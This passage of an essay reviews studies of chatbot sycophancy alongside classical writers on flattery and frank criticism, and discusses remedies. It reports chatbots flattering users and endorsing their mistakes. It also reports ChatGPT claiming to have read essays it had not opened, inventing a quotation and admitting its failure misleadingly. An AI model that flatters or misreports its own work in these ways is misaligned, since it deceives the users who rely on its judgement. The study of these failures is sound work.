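A poet may enjoy a compliment even while believing it is flattery. *Silicon sycophants* (Fogg and Nass, 1997) tested a similar possibility with computers. Forty-one people worked with a computer on a cooperative task and received one of three kinds of feedback. Some received praise that they believed reflected the quality of their contributions, some received praise after learning that it was unrelated to their contributions, and the rest received generic feedback without praise.

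The people who knew the praise was empty still felt better, and thought they had done better, than those who received generic feedback. They also thought more highly of the computer. They reacted similarly to the people who believed the praise was sincere.

Disbelief apparently protects people from flattery less than an author might hope. But each group in Fogg and Nass's study had only about 14 people, and it isn't clear that anyone was harmed. Participants finished in a good mood, with a slightly inflated idea of how they had done, and the study did not test whether this made them worse at anything.

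### Praise, agreement and validation

Later experiments are mostly larger, but they vary something other than praise of a person's work. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) had people discuss politics with chatbots that supported or challenged their opinions. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave students a chatbot that endorsed their mistakes about a program. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people whom a chatbot supported in a quarrel. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) covers choices about money, fairness and other matters.

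| Study | Participants | What the machine praised or affirmed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fogg and Nass | 41 | Contributions to a shared task | Generic feedback |
| Rathje and colleagues | 3,285 in three experiments | Political opinions | A challenging chatbot, a chat about pets and, in two experiments, an ordinary chatbot |
| Bo and colleagues | 24 | Mistaken beliefs about a program | A chatbot that corrected them |
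| Cheng and colleagues | 2,405 in three experiments | Conduct in a quarrel | A reply that did not take the user's side |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 1,510 | The choice a person was leaning towards | No conversation |

Only Fogg and Nass varied praise of something the participants had contributed. The other four studies varied agreement or validation, so they can't establish that praising a person's work does harm. A chatbot that endorses a false theory gives its user bad information to act on, but inflated praise of a poem may only improve the poet's mood, unless she is deciding whether to revise it.

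Praise and agreement are easy to confuse, even in research. Ye and colleagues cite Bo and colleagues' paper as work on explicit praise, presumably because it opens with ChatGPT calling a user's design one of the most intelligent it has seen. But Bo and colleagues' experiment varied only agreement. In a sample exchange, even the less sycophantic chatbot says "Great idea" before correcting the student.

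### Do people think better of themselves?

In Rathje and colleagues' first experiment, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the researchers told one version of the chatbot to validate people's views, told another to question them, and gave a third version no special instructions. A control group chatted about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people and the newer GPT-5, on abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

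Brief conversations about politics with sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. The sycophantic chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Support for a political opinion evidently made people think better of themselves more generally.

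This gives some support to Plutarch's claim that flattery makes people conceited and damages their self-knowledge. But Rathje and colleagues measured people's opinions of themselves with a questionnaire soon after a short conversation, which doesn't show a change of character. Ordinary chatbots may also be less dangerous than specially instructed ones. Conlon and Schwardmann report that standard models had no effect on political attitudes in these experiments.

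In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, some versions of a sycophantic chatbot validated the user's opinion without offering any facts, and others supplied facts that supported it. Opinions became more extreme and certain mainly because of the one-sided facts, while people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation.

For an author, the closest equivalent to one-sided facts is probably feedback that accurately describes a story's merits but omits its faults. If the political result also holds for fiction, the omissions would do more than the compliments to convince her that the story is finished. However, she might enjoy the compliments more, and they are what would bring her back to the model.

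### Learning and performance

Bo and colleagues tested 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each student tried to fix two faulty programs, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a more corrective chatbot, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about what the student had misunderstood, but the sycophantic one was also told to support the student's beliefs.

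A student might ask, for instance, how to stop a model from underfitting, which means being too simple to capture the patterns in the data. But the model's actual problem is overfitting, which means learning its training examples too closely and doing badly on new ones. The corrective chatbot would normally point out the mistake, while the sycophantic one would help the student try to fix underfitting.

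Students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's predictions with the corrective chatbot and 4.8% with the sycophantic one. The second figure is statistically indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied greatly between students, but the same 24 people used both chatbots, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.003).

The students asked the two chatbots about the same number of mistaken questions and relied on them about equally often. But they spent about 47% of their sessions following unhelpful advice from the sycophantic chatbot, compared with about 3% for the other. One student spent several turns fixing errors in code that had nothing to do with the problem, and said afterwards, "when I don't know, I just follow the chatbot".

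Bo and colleagues also had the students rate their confidence in 12 statements about each program before and after using the chatbot. The corrective chatbot shifted mistaken beliefs towards the truth, but the sycophantic one barely changed them. This supports Horace's point about the copyist who keeps making the same mistake, since a student who hears that his theory is sound has no reason to give it up. The harm was smaller for students who used chatbots often. The number of correct beliefs did not differ reliably between the two chatbots, so they differed mainly in their effect on students' confidence.

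Seventeen of the 24 students failed to notice the sycophancy. They rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, although they sensed that they had improved the program more with the corrective one. One student blamed the poor result with the sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions. Another rejected an accurate correction, continued to believe the original theory and gave the corrective chatbot a low score for reliability.

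The size of the difference depends partly on how good the critic was. The corrective chatbot had more information than an ordinary assistant would, because an intermediate model with access to the solutions gave it a description of each student's misconceptions. An equivalent for fiction is hard to imagine, because nobody can give a chatbot the correct version of a short story. The experiment shows that endorsing mistakes can ruin a beginner's work within a quarter of an hour, but not that a beginner would do any worse if the right correction came with too many compliments.

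*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* studies learning differently, using a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. In the original, people are told that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and they propose other sets of numbers to work out the rule. Many guess "even numbers that go up by two" and propose only sets that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12. Every answer is "yes", so they become more confident, but the rule is only that the numbers increase.

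*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) had 557 people try to discover a rule with AI feedback that tended to confirm their guess, feedback that tended to contradict it, or feedback from an unmodified GPT model. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the results as evidence that using AI may strengthen people's tendency to look for confirmation. In a puzzle like this, feedback can mislead even when every statement in it is true. An author who hears only about the chapters that work could similarly become surer of the whole book.

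### Trust and reliance

In a preprint, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that people rated the quality of sycophantic responses, which took their side in a quarrel, 9% higher on average. This held for both imagined quarrels and their own. People also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

Fortune (2026) reported that the number of people likely to return was 13% higher with the sycophantic chatbot. Participants rated their likelihood of returning from 1 to 7, so the 13% is more likely the difference between the average ratings. Each participant saw only one kind of response, so nobody chose flattery over criticism.

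Conlon and Schwardmann let people try an ordinary assistant and a more sycophantic one on different tasks, without telling them which was which. People found the more sycophantic assistant less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less inclined to use it again, though the evidence for this is weaker.

These findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a supportive chatbot with one that didn't take the user's side, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable assistant with a more agreeable one. People may like some support but find a great deal of it tiresome.

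People may also be poor judges of which critic is fair. Rathje and colleagues' participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the challenging ones highly biased. They had some reason to distrust the challenging chatbots, which the researchers had told to question whatever the user believed, but the sycophantic chatbots were just as one-sided. The result resembles the reaction of Quintilian's pupils, who resented their master's measured praise after hearing their classmates shout. It supports the general idea that agreement makes disagreement look unfair, though, unlike the boys, nobody in the experiment went from one source of feedback to the other.

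The evidence of reliance is more limited than the word "dependence" in Cheng and colleagues' title suggests. They asked people right after one conversation whether they would return, but did not record whether they actually did. Mishra (2024), in *AI's Honey Trap*, fears that systems designed to praise us and agree with us will make critical feedback harder to find. To test this for authors, researchers would have to follow them for months and count how often they still showed their drafts to other people.

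### Decisions and conduct

The clearest harm Cheng and colleagues measured was to people's judgement of themselves in a quarrel. In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom most people on an internet forum had judged to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, they described a real quarrel of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was, on a scale from 1 to 7, when the response was sycophantic.

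| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined quarrel, with replies presented as human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Real quarrel, discussed live | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for real quarrels, where people knew much more than a chatbot could tell them. Cheng and colleagues describe the fall of 0.49 in willingness to repair as a reduction of about 10%, which puts the average at roughly 4.4 after the sycophantic conversation, still above the middle of the scale. The experiment had no group that skipped the conversation, so part of the difference may come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more contrite.

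Neither a warm style nor telling people that a human had written the reply detectably changed either judgement, but people who considered the adviser more objective were influenced more by its sycophancy. Plutarch would have expected this, because the clever flatterer he describes first establishes a reputation for speaking his mind. An author who chooses an AI assistant because she thinks a machine has no reason to flatter her could likewise be more influenced by its flattery.

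Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring conclusion about decisions. Their 1,510 participants each completed ten of 30 tasks, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings or deciding how much of three dollars to give a stranger. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. One group then decided without AI, while the others first talked for up to four minutes with either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

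Among people who decided alone, the final choices of the two camps differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. After a conversation with the ordinary assistant, the difference was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, a reduction of about a fifth, even though 62% of the assistant's arguments supported the user's leaning. If sycophancy pushes people further in the direction they already favour, the difference should have grown. Of the 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that it would.

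This is probably because the ordinary assistant, though agreeable, also told people things they had overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, people who used it made errors 0.12 standard deviations smaller than people who decided alone. With the more sycophantic assistant, 77% of the arguments supported the user's leaning, and people with opposing leanings ended up about as far apart as they would have been without any conversation. The extra sycophancy therefore removed most of the benefit of asking for advice.

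The more sycophantic assistant also increased people's certainty more than the ordinary one did and improved their accuracy less, though the difference in accuracy was not always statistically reliable. Becoming more certain with less reason is close to what ancient writers feared from flattery.

Conlon and Schwardmann also compared the share of supporting arguments, the amount of agreement and the amount of flattery in the conversations. Flattery was the weakest predictor of how far people's choices moved. This is weaker evidence than Rathje and colleagues' third experiment because Conlon and Schwardmann did not vary flattery separately. Both studies suggest, however, that the choice of arguments influences people more than pleasant language does.

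An author deciding whether to submit a manuscript may have spent years on it and badly wants one particular answer. Few people doing these tasks can have cared that much about forecasting a hypothetical company's earnings. The author might therefore be harder to persuade with a counterargument and easier to please with a supporting one.

### Essays that ChatGPT had not read

In one case that does involve writing, Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose which of her essays to include in a letter to a literary agent. She published screenshots of the conversation in her blog post "Diabolus Ex Machina", and Stone and Stojnić reproduce parts of it in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*.

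When Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which essays were strongest, it replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". She then sent a link to an essay, and ChatGPT called it "a stunning piece" and praised its emotional clarity without having retrieved the text. The contractor's hired applauders in Pliny's courthouse also praised speeches they weren't following.

Guinzburg became suspicious because ChatGPT's comments on a later essay didn't mention Madonna or Instagram. ChatGPT told her that it was reading "every word" and quoted a line, which she had not written, about Instagram as "a collective adolescent breakdown". It eventually admitted that it had been unable to open that essay, but suggested that it could usually read the ones on another site, Medium. Stone and Stojnić point out that it hadn't read those either, so the admission was also misleading.

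The case shows that an assistant could praise an essay in convincing detail without access to it. Such praise contains no information about the essay's quality, even if it happens to fit. The case can't show how often this happened or whether current assistants would do the same. Much of the failure was also fabrication, which is a different fault from overpraise, and invented criticism of an unread essay would be equally useless.

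Guinzburg caught the deception because ChatGPT quoted lines that she knew she hadn't written. An author has no such easy way to recognise praise for a merit that her essay lacks. If ChatGPT had only offered praise such as "stunning" and "beautifully restrained", she might have gone on to choose her essays on its advice.

Horace's warning about ridicule would apply once the work reaches a literary agent, the first reader with no reason to be kind, but none of the experiments described here followed an author that far. Du and colleagues note that people usually flatter one another in front of others, whereas an assistant's user is normally alone. When Philoxenus said "Pitiful!", Dionysius could have looked at how his other guests reacted, but someone reading a chatbot's compliments at home usually can't check them against anyone else's reaction.

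### Conversations that ended in delusion

The most serious reported harms come from much longer conversations, among people who are not typical users. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. The users or their families had reported psychological harm from a chatbot, and many came from a support group. The researchers left out logs that showed no evidence of delusion. One user whose logs they kept died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

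More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained markers of sycophancy. A language model applied the labels, which matched the researchers' labels on a sample about as well as the researchers' matched one another's. But because there was no comparison group of ordinary users, the figure can't show whether these chatbots were unusually sycophantic or whether their sycophancy caused the delusions. People with grand ideas may also invite more affirmation by sharing them.

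The logs show that sycophantic language and serious delusion can occur together for thousands of messages, but they provide very little evidence about the risk to a novelist whose chapter a model calls superb.

### Does inflated praise make later work worse?

Plutarch and Carneades thought that flattery spoils a person's skill, and experiments on praising children come closer to testing this than the chatbot studies do. Brummelman, Thomaes and colleagues (2014) had 240 children aged 8 to 12 copy a painting by Van Gogh. Each child received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called the copy "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful" or gave no praise. The children then chose which pictures to copy next, knowing that they would learn more from the difficult ones but make more mistakes.

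Children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures after the inflated praise than after the ordinary kind, while children with high self-esteem chose harder ones. The extra adverb seems to have discouraged some children and encouraged others, perhaps because a child who doubts herself worries about living up to "incredibly". Bion was right that praise can make some people more ambitious, but Plutarch was also right that people, unlike fields, can suffer from it.

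The experiment measured which task the children chose, not how well they drew. A child who habitually avoided difficult pictures would probably progress more slowly, but a single choice is weak evidence of a habit. Adults who write may also respond differently, particularly to praise from software.

Mueller and Dweck (1998) measured how praise affected children's later performance on puzzles. They praised some ten- and eleven-year-olds for being clever and others for working hard, then gave them a set of problems on which they did badly. On the next set, the children praised for being clever did worse than those praised for working hard. This became a popular argument for praising the process rather than the person. However, Li and Bates (2019) tested the idea with more than 600 Chinese children and found little sign that praise for intelligence harmed performance, so the effect is less dependable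 than its popularity suggests.

Even if Mueller and Dweck's finding were dependable, it would apply only partly to language models. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that models seldom call their users brilliant and mostly praise what the user has produced. Mueller and Dweck also compared two kinds of praise and did not ask whether either was more than the child deserved.

The chatbot experiments leave open whether praise does any harm of its own when the author also knows what is wrong with the story, which is part of Plutarch's claim. Bo and colleagues' students suffered mostly from the lack of correction. A direct test with authors would be easy to design. Researchers could ask people to write a story, give everyone the same accurate criticism, and add inflated praise for a randomly chosen half. Everyone would then revise the story and write another, and readers who didn't know who had been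 praised would judge both. A separate comparison would have to leave out the criticism, since an author may fail to improve either because praise made her complacent or because nobody mentioned the fault.

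## What does an honest critic do, and can a language model be one?

Horace's example of an honest critic is Quintilius, who told his friends which lines were wrong. He appears in the *Ars Poetica* (438–444) straight after the weeping guest. Horace describes only what Quintilius did when someone read him a poem.

Quintilius was a real man and a friend of Virgil's. He had been dead for over ten years when Horace wrote these lines, and Horace had mourned him in an ode (1.24), doubting that naked Truth would ever find his equal. The portrait is therefore partly a tribute and may leave out his lapses.

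### What Quintilius did with a bad line

Quintilius began by saying, "Change this, please, and this." He pointed to particular lines rather than judging the whole poem. A poet can act on such criticism, but not on "Lovely!" or "Dreadful!" Quintilius also didn't suggest better lines of his own, so the poem remained the poet's work.

When the poet replied that he had tried two or three times and could do no better, Quintilius told him to delete the verses and put them back on the anvil. He apparently took repeated failure as a sign that more polishing wouldn't help, and he didn't give the verses credit for the poet's effort.

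If the poet preferred defending a fault to fixing it, Quintilius said no more and left him to love himself and his work alone, without a rival. The joke is good, but Horace makes his case easier by calling the line a fault. Quintilius would have met a poet who had an excellent reason for an odd line with the same silence.

The most studied failing of language models is the opposite one, giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Quintilius neither gave in nor argued, and his friends presumably knew that his silence wasn't consent. An assistant has to answer each message, but it could similarly reply that it still thinks the line is weak and move on to the next line.

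### The marks of an Aristarchus

Horace then describes what any honest and sensible critic will do (445–450).

| Fault | The critic's response |
|---|---|
| Lifeless verses | Condemns them |
| Harsh verses | Finds fault with them |
| Inelegant verses | Puts a black stroke beside them |
| Showy ornament | Cuts it |
| Obscurity | Makes the poet explain |
| Ambiguity | Challenges it |
| Anything else that should change | Marks it |

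Horace says such a man will be an Aristarchus. Aristarchus ran the library at Alexandria in the second century BC and edited Homer. He marked lines in the margin that he thought Homer hadn't written, but generally left them in the text, so readers could see his judgement and disagree with it. Rutherford's *Poetics and Literary Criticism* describes him as Horace's model of the judicious critic, though the critic Horace describes is fiercer, since he also cuts text.

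Every fault in the list concerns wording. This is odd, because the *Ars Poetica* opens by ridiculing a painting of a human head on a horse's neck, and soon mocks a craftsman who can model fingernails and wavy hair in bronze but can't make a whole statue. A critic who used only the list could perfect every line of a poem with a hopeless plan. The models that Rashkin and colleagues tested on damaged stories had roughly this weakness.

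Horace advises Piso's elder son to read anything he writes to the critic Tarpa, to his father and to Horace himself, and then to put it away until the ninth year. By then the author should be able to read it almost as a stranger would. Horace followed at least the first part of this advice. Rutherford notes that he thanked the poet Tibullus for his frank opinion of the satires, and named about a dozen other readers whose judgement he valued. Horace was frank about Tibullus's work too, making fun of his "pitiful elegies" in an ode.

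Several of these readers were poets with reputations of their own. That independence may have helped them be honest more than any method did, because they didn't need Horace's dinners and could tell him when they disliked his verses.

### Plutarch's rules for frankness

Horace says little about the critic's manner. Plutarch discusses it at length, though he is more concerned with a friend's conduct than with the friend's poems. He thinks few people have the courage to be frank, and that most of those who have it merely scold. He compares frankness to a medicine, which causes useless pain if the doctor gives it at the wrong time.

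Plutarch also thinks that harsh critics help flatterers. He says that people who are blamed at the wrong time run to flatterers as water runs off steep ground into a valley. He calls causing pain that does no good the most shameful way to avoid being called a flatterer. Harsh criticism plausibly drives authors to flatterers too, since a poet whose work one reader has savaged will probably show his next poem to a kinder reader.

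A frank friend should have no private grievance. Plutarch observes that in the *Iliad*, Agamemnon can't bear fairly moderate criticism from Achilles, who is angry on his own account, but accepts much harsher words from Odysseus, who isn't. The friend should also avoid mockery, just as a surgeon avoids flourishes with the knife. Antiphon's answer to Dionysius, the tyrant who wrote tragedies, was brave and witty but unlikely to improve anyone. When Dionysius asked what kind of bronze was best, Antiphon said it was the kind the Athenians had used for their statues of two tyrant-killers, and Dionysius had him put to death.

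Timing also matters. Plutarch advises against frankness over wine, which makes people quick to anger, and against reproaching someone who has just suffered a disaster. In the passage, available on Perseus, the online library of classical texts, a king who has fled from his defeat at Pydna stabs two companions for reciting all his mistakes. An author who has just had a rejection is probably no better able to listen to criticism than the king was.

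Criticism should also be private. Plutarch repeats a story that Pythagoras rebuked a devoted pupil in front of others, the young man hanged himself, and Pythagoras never again corrected anyone with a third person present. Plutarch considers public correction a kind of showing off, and compares critics who do it to doctors who operate in theatres to attract patients.

Plutarch's advice about praise is more useful to a critic than a general instruction to be nice. In the chapters on Perseus, he recommends mixing in a little praise that reminds a man of his own best conduct, so that he feels ashamed of falling below it. He thinks that comparing the man with somebody better, other than his parents, only makes him sullen. A critic following this advice would tell a novelist that her fifth chapter lacks the tension of her second, and wouldn't mention a rival's book. The praise gives her a standard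 she has already shown she can reach.

### Which of these rules can a model follow?

A language model meets several of Plutarch's conditions by default. It has no old quarrel with the author, isn't a rival poet, and usually replies in private. It can also mix praise and blame in any proportion. Timing is harder, because the model may have no information about, for example, a rejection that morning unless the author mentions it.

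Plutarch's rule about a critic's standing is the hardest for a model to follow. He says that a critic's character must back up his frankness, and that a critic who is no better than his friend should include himself in the reproach. A human editor can truthfully say, "I always overwrite my endings too," but a model that wrote this to be companionable would be making it up.

Horace was more relaxed about a critic's standing. He says that since he is writing nothing himself, he will be a grindstone, which sharpens steel though it can't cut. He is partly joking, because he says this in the middle of a poem, but the image points to a different kind of authority, which comes from being useful. For a model, the equivalent of good character might be a record of finding faults that researchers had planted in stories and leaving sound stories alone. The results from Rashkin and colleagues suggest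 that the models they tested would not have earned much authority this way.

### How long should a critic persist?

The Epicurean philosopher Philodemus treated frank criticism as a teacher's skill. His book on it survives in fragments on charred papyri from Herculaneum and consists of notes he took at the lectures of his teacher, Zeno of Sidon. Glad explains that Philodemus considered the skill "conjectural", like a doctor's or a ship's pilot's, meaning that no rule holds in every case and even a wise teacher can misjudge a pupil.

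The teacher could mix praise with blame, or use blame alone if the pupil would not otherwise pay attention. Philodemus preferred gentleness, especially with beginners, because young people who are mocked lose heart and stop listening. He reserved harsh criticism for stubborn pupils. Horace's Quintilius stopped once a poet defended his fault, but Philodemus's teacher tells a stubborn pupil "again and again" that he is doing wrong. Philodemus points out that doctors also treat patients whom they don't expect to recover.

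The difference probably comes from what was at stake. Philodemus's pupils had joined a community to improve their characters, and a teacher who gave up on one was abandoning him to his vices, whereas a poet who ignored Quintilius only kept a bad line. For most writing, Quintilius's restraint seems right, because the author has the right to decide what goes in her book and a critic who repeats himself becomes a nuisance. But a serious fault might deserve a second mention if she is about to send the manuscript to an agent.

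Philodemus also worried about a pupil who only pretends to accept criticism, and about illustrious people, who are used to gracious conversation and blame criticism on envy. Dionysius had blamed envy when Philoxenus criticized his verses.

A teacher who adjusts his manner to each pupil may end up adjusting his honesty too. Something similar happened with Tan and colleagues' models when a prompt mentioned a student's disability. Philodemus would vary how strongly the teacher criticized, but he still expected him to correct the fault. One of his methods is harder to defend. Glad reports that the teacher might claim errors as his own in order to teach, which sounds kind but isn't very frank if he never made them.

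### Do listeners owe an author applause?

Pliny thought that a listener could fail an author by being too reserved. In letter 6.17, translated on Attalus, he describes men who sat through a friend's reading like deaf-mutes. He calls them lazy, arrogant and mad for spending a whole day making an enemy of the friend they had come to hear. He says that a listener should praise other writers whether they are better than he is, worse or equally good.

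Pliny's reasons for praising other writers have little to do with their work. If a better writer deserves no praise, then you deserve none either. If an equal or an inferior looks impressive, you look more impressive for matching or beating him. Pliny adds that he admires everyone who does anything at all in literature, because it is so difficult. Applause of this kind is a courtesy among colleagues, and an author learns little about his work from it.

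Pliny believed this particular work was perfect, so he was partly complaining that the audience had withheld praise it deserved. But his judgement was not always disinterested. A few letters later (6.21), he describes a comedy by Vergilius Romanus as a possible model for future writers, and his only criticism is that the author was too generous about Pliny. He promises to coax a copy out of the author. In Juvenal's satire, flatterers praise bad books and ask for copies.

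Yet Pliny also wanted correction. *Pliny on Reading a Written Work before an Audience* (2011) reproduces a letter (5.3) in which he says he reads aloud because awe of an audience makes an author a keener critic of his own work, and because the listeners act as a panel of experts on doubtful points. In a later letter (7.17), he tells the senator Celer that he recites to discover his slips. Pliny first revises alone, then reads to two or three friends, then gives the text to others for written notes, and only then recites to a larger group.

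This arrangement suggests how Pliny could want both applause and criticism. A few trusted readers had marked the faults before the recitation, so he could accept some politeness from everyone else. An author who shows her work only to a polite assistant gets the applause without the earlier criticism.

### Does asking for honesty work?

The patron who serves sow's udder in Persius's first satire also says he loves the truth and wants to hear it about himself. Persius asks how the man's guests could tell him, then does it for them, calling him a bald trifler with a paunch that sticks out a foot and a half. Later, someone warns Persius that if he scrapes tender ears with biting truth, great men's doorsteps may grow cold to him. The patron's request doesn't protect his guests, because he can still stop inviting them.

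In Martial's version (8.76), Gallicus begs for the truth whenever he recites his work or pleads a case, and says nothing would please him more. Martial finally tells him something "as true as truth itself", that Gallicus does not enjoy hearing the truth. The answer is clever partly because it still avoids saying what Martial thought of the recitation.

Unlike a Roman guest, a language model doesn't risk losing a dinner invitation if it criticises an author's work, so asking it to be honest might work better. But people who ask for honesty may still prefer a reply that sounds candid and is mostly favourable. If they rewarded such replies during training, the model could have learned to respond to "be honest" by sounding franker while giving much the same verdict.

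Sharma and colleagues tried a request for honesty at a different point in the process. They generated many answers, used Claude 2's preference model to score each one after an inserted exchange in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed to provide them, and kept the answer with the highest score. The answers chosen this way were less sycophantic than those the same preference model chose without the exchange. The preference model could evidently recognise less sycophantic answers to some extent, but didn't fully use this ability by default. This is encouraging for developers, though it is weaker evidence for authors, who can type "be honest" to the assistant but can't change how a preference model scored its answers in training.

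An author can also pretend that somebody else wrote the poem. The assistants that Sharma and colleagues tested were less positive when users said "I did not write the poem", so pretending probably makes the response less warm. It doesn't necessarily make the verdict fairer, since a false byline also creates expectations. Martial, for example, complains (8.69) that Vacerra admires only dead poets, and says that pleasing him isn't worth dying for.

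Asking a model to be harsh can make it too critical, as saved notes did in *The Memory Trap*, where they turned Claude Opus 4.7 from praise to fault-finding. "Find the ten worst problems in this story" is likely to have a similar effect, because it assumes that there are ten. An author then can't tell from the reply whether her story is bad.

Few published experiments seem to have tested requests for harsh criticism on creative writing. An author can run a rough check by making the same request about a published story she admires. If the assistant criticizes that story as harshly as hers, the severity came from the request. She could also ask the assistant to point out which lines to change, as Quintilius did, since she can then judge for herself whether each complaint is fair.

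### What developers ask of their assistants

Developers have written rules against flattery that cover a user's own work. OpenAI's Model Spec says that an assistant asked to critique someone's work should be a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a standard of honesty that few Romans would have met. It forbids even white lies, such as telling someone you love a gift you dislike, and asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasise and put it kindly, but may not use selective emphasis to create a false impression. This seems to rule out a reply that praises a story's dialogue but never mentions that the plot makes no sense. The constitution therefore comes fairly close to addressing implicit sycophancy, despite Ye and colleagues' doubts.

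Measurements show how far a model follows its developer's rules. After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI began reporting results from a test for sycophancy. In the GPT-5 system card, a safety report published with the model in August 2025, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

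OpenAI had also used a score for sycophancy as a reward signal when training GPT-5. This is sensible, but it makes the test less independent, because a model can learn to score well on a particular measure without becoming much franker. The measurements of real use are better evidence, though they depend on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy and don't separate out comments on users' writing. Anthropic's rate for conversations about personal guidance has the same limitation. Neither company's figures measure how often an assistant calls a weak chapter strong, which is what an author would want to know.

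### Penalising flattery during training

In 2024, Papadatos and Freedman tried to correct the preference model itself, without asking people for better ratings. They used a linear probe, a very simple classifier that estimates from a model's internal activity whether some feature is present. As the preference model processed an answer, the probe produced a sycophancy score, *S*, which was positive if the answer looked sycophantic and negative if it didn't.

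They subtracted this from the ordinary score, *R*, to get a corrected one:

*R̂* = *R* − λ*S*

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. In an invented example, a gushing comment on a poem has *R* = 2.0 and *S* = 3, while a measured comment has *R* = 1.8 and *S* = −1. The ordinary score favours the gushing comment, but setting λ to 0.2 reverses the order, with corrected scores of 1.4 for the gushing comment and 2.0 for the measured one. Papadatos and Freedman chose λ so that, across different comments on a poem, the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the ordinary score, which therefore still counted for more.

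Training the probe to detect sycophancy was harder than the formula suggests. When the researchers trained it only on questions of opinion, it learned to penalise all agreement, including agreement that the earth is round. They therefore added film reviews that the user had labelled as positive or negative, and counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's label was wrong. They also added open questions, such as whether to agree that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy, and comments on poems that the user liked or disliked. The whole collection had only about 400 examples.

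They tested the corrected score on poems by repeating the experiment with UltraRM. Choosing from more comments had originally made the feedback more sycophantic, but with the corrected score it made the feedback less sycophantic. They did not train an assistant with the corrected score. Training could have given a different result, because reinforcement learning gives a model many more opportunities to find answers that a probe scores wrongly.

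The result also doesn't show whether the comments became more accurate. In the training examples about poems, the "non-sycophantic" comment was always neutral, whatever the poem was like. Quintilius, who told people to delete their verses, might therefore not score as well as a critic who gave every poem the same lukewarm paragraph.

Papadatos and Freedman point out that probes can be brittle and that outsiders can't use the method on most leading models, because developers don't release their preference models. A developer could reduce a model's praise directly by using the praise direction that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in 2025, but this would presumably reduce deserved praise as well.

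### Specific praise beside specific criticism

Another remedy is to change what the assistant has to produce. In *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought*, Liu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten tutors at US university writing centres, where students get help with drafts. They then built a tool called Writor around the tutors' methods. To explain the shortcomings of existing assistants, one tutor said that "ChatGPT sounds like the classmate who didn't do the reading".

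Writor first asks the author about the task, the likely readers and what she wants to improve, then suggests goals for the revision. It attaches up to five criticisms and three compliments to highlighted passages in her draft. The criticisms are questions, examples or a reader's reactions. The tool's instructions forbid wording that she could paste in, so she does the rewriting herself, as the poet did with Quintilius. One of the tutors follows a similar rule and never gives a student more than four consecutive words.

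Empty praise is harder to give when each compliment is tied to a passage. Horace's guest would have struggled with this, because to praise the second sentence he would have had to say something about it that the author could check.

Two of the researchers audited Writor's output on four texts. They judged all 60 criticisms appropriate to the sentences they addressed, and 33 of the 36 compliments specific to the details of the text. They also compared Writor with a single prompt asking for praise and constructive criticism. Writor's compliments were 20% more specific and its criticisms 74% more specific, as measured by a count of noun phrases. Its compliments were 52% more positive in tone.

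Liu and colleagues count the warmer tone as an improvement because they wanted to encourage students. It could also be a sign of overpraise, and they did not test whether the compliments were deserved. The audit's 36 compliments and 60 criticisms are in an exact ratio of three to five, so Writor apparently gives every draft three compliments and five criticisms. An author would learn something about eight passages, but not whether her essay as a whole was brilliant or dreadful.

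Thirty writing teachers, tutors and AI researchers then reviewed the tool, using their own writing or sample essays and cover letters. They considered its approach to feedback at least as good as that of ordinary chatbots, but did not think it matched the depth of human teaching. The strongest support came from teachers who were sceptical of AI. A review by experts can't show whether authors write better after using Writor.

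### Models that review one another

Journals often hide an author's name from reviewers so that it can't influence them. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) used the term "blind peer review" for something different. Three copies of a model, each with its own persona, such as a humanistic or an ecological writer, wrote science fiction stories of about 300 words. They commented on one another's drafts, then revised their own without seeing the others' revisions. The purpose was to keep the stories from becoming alike.

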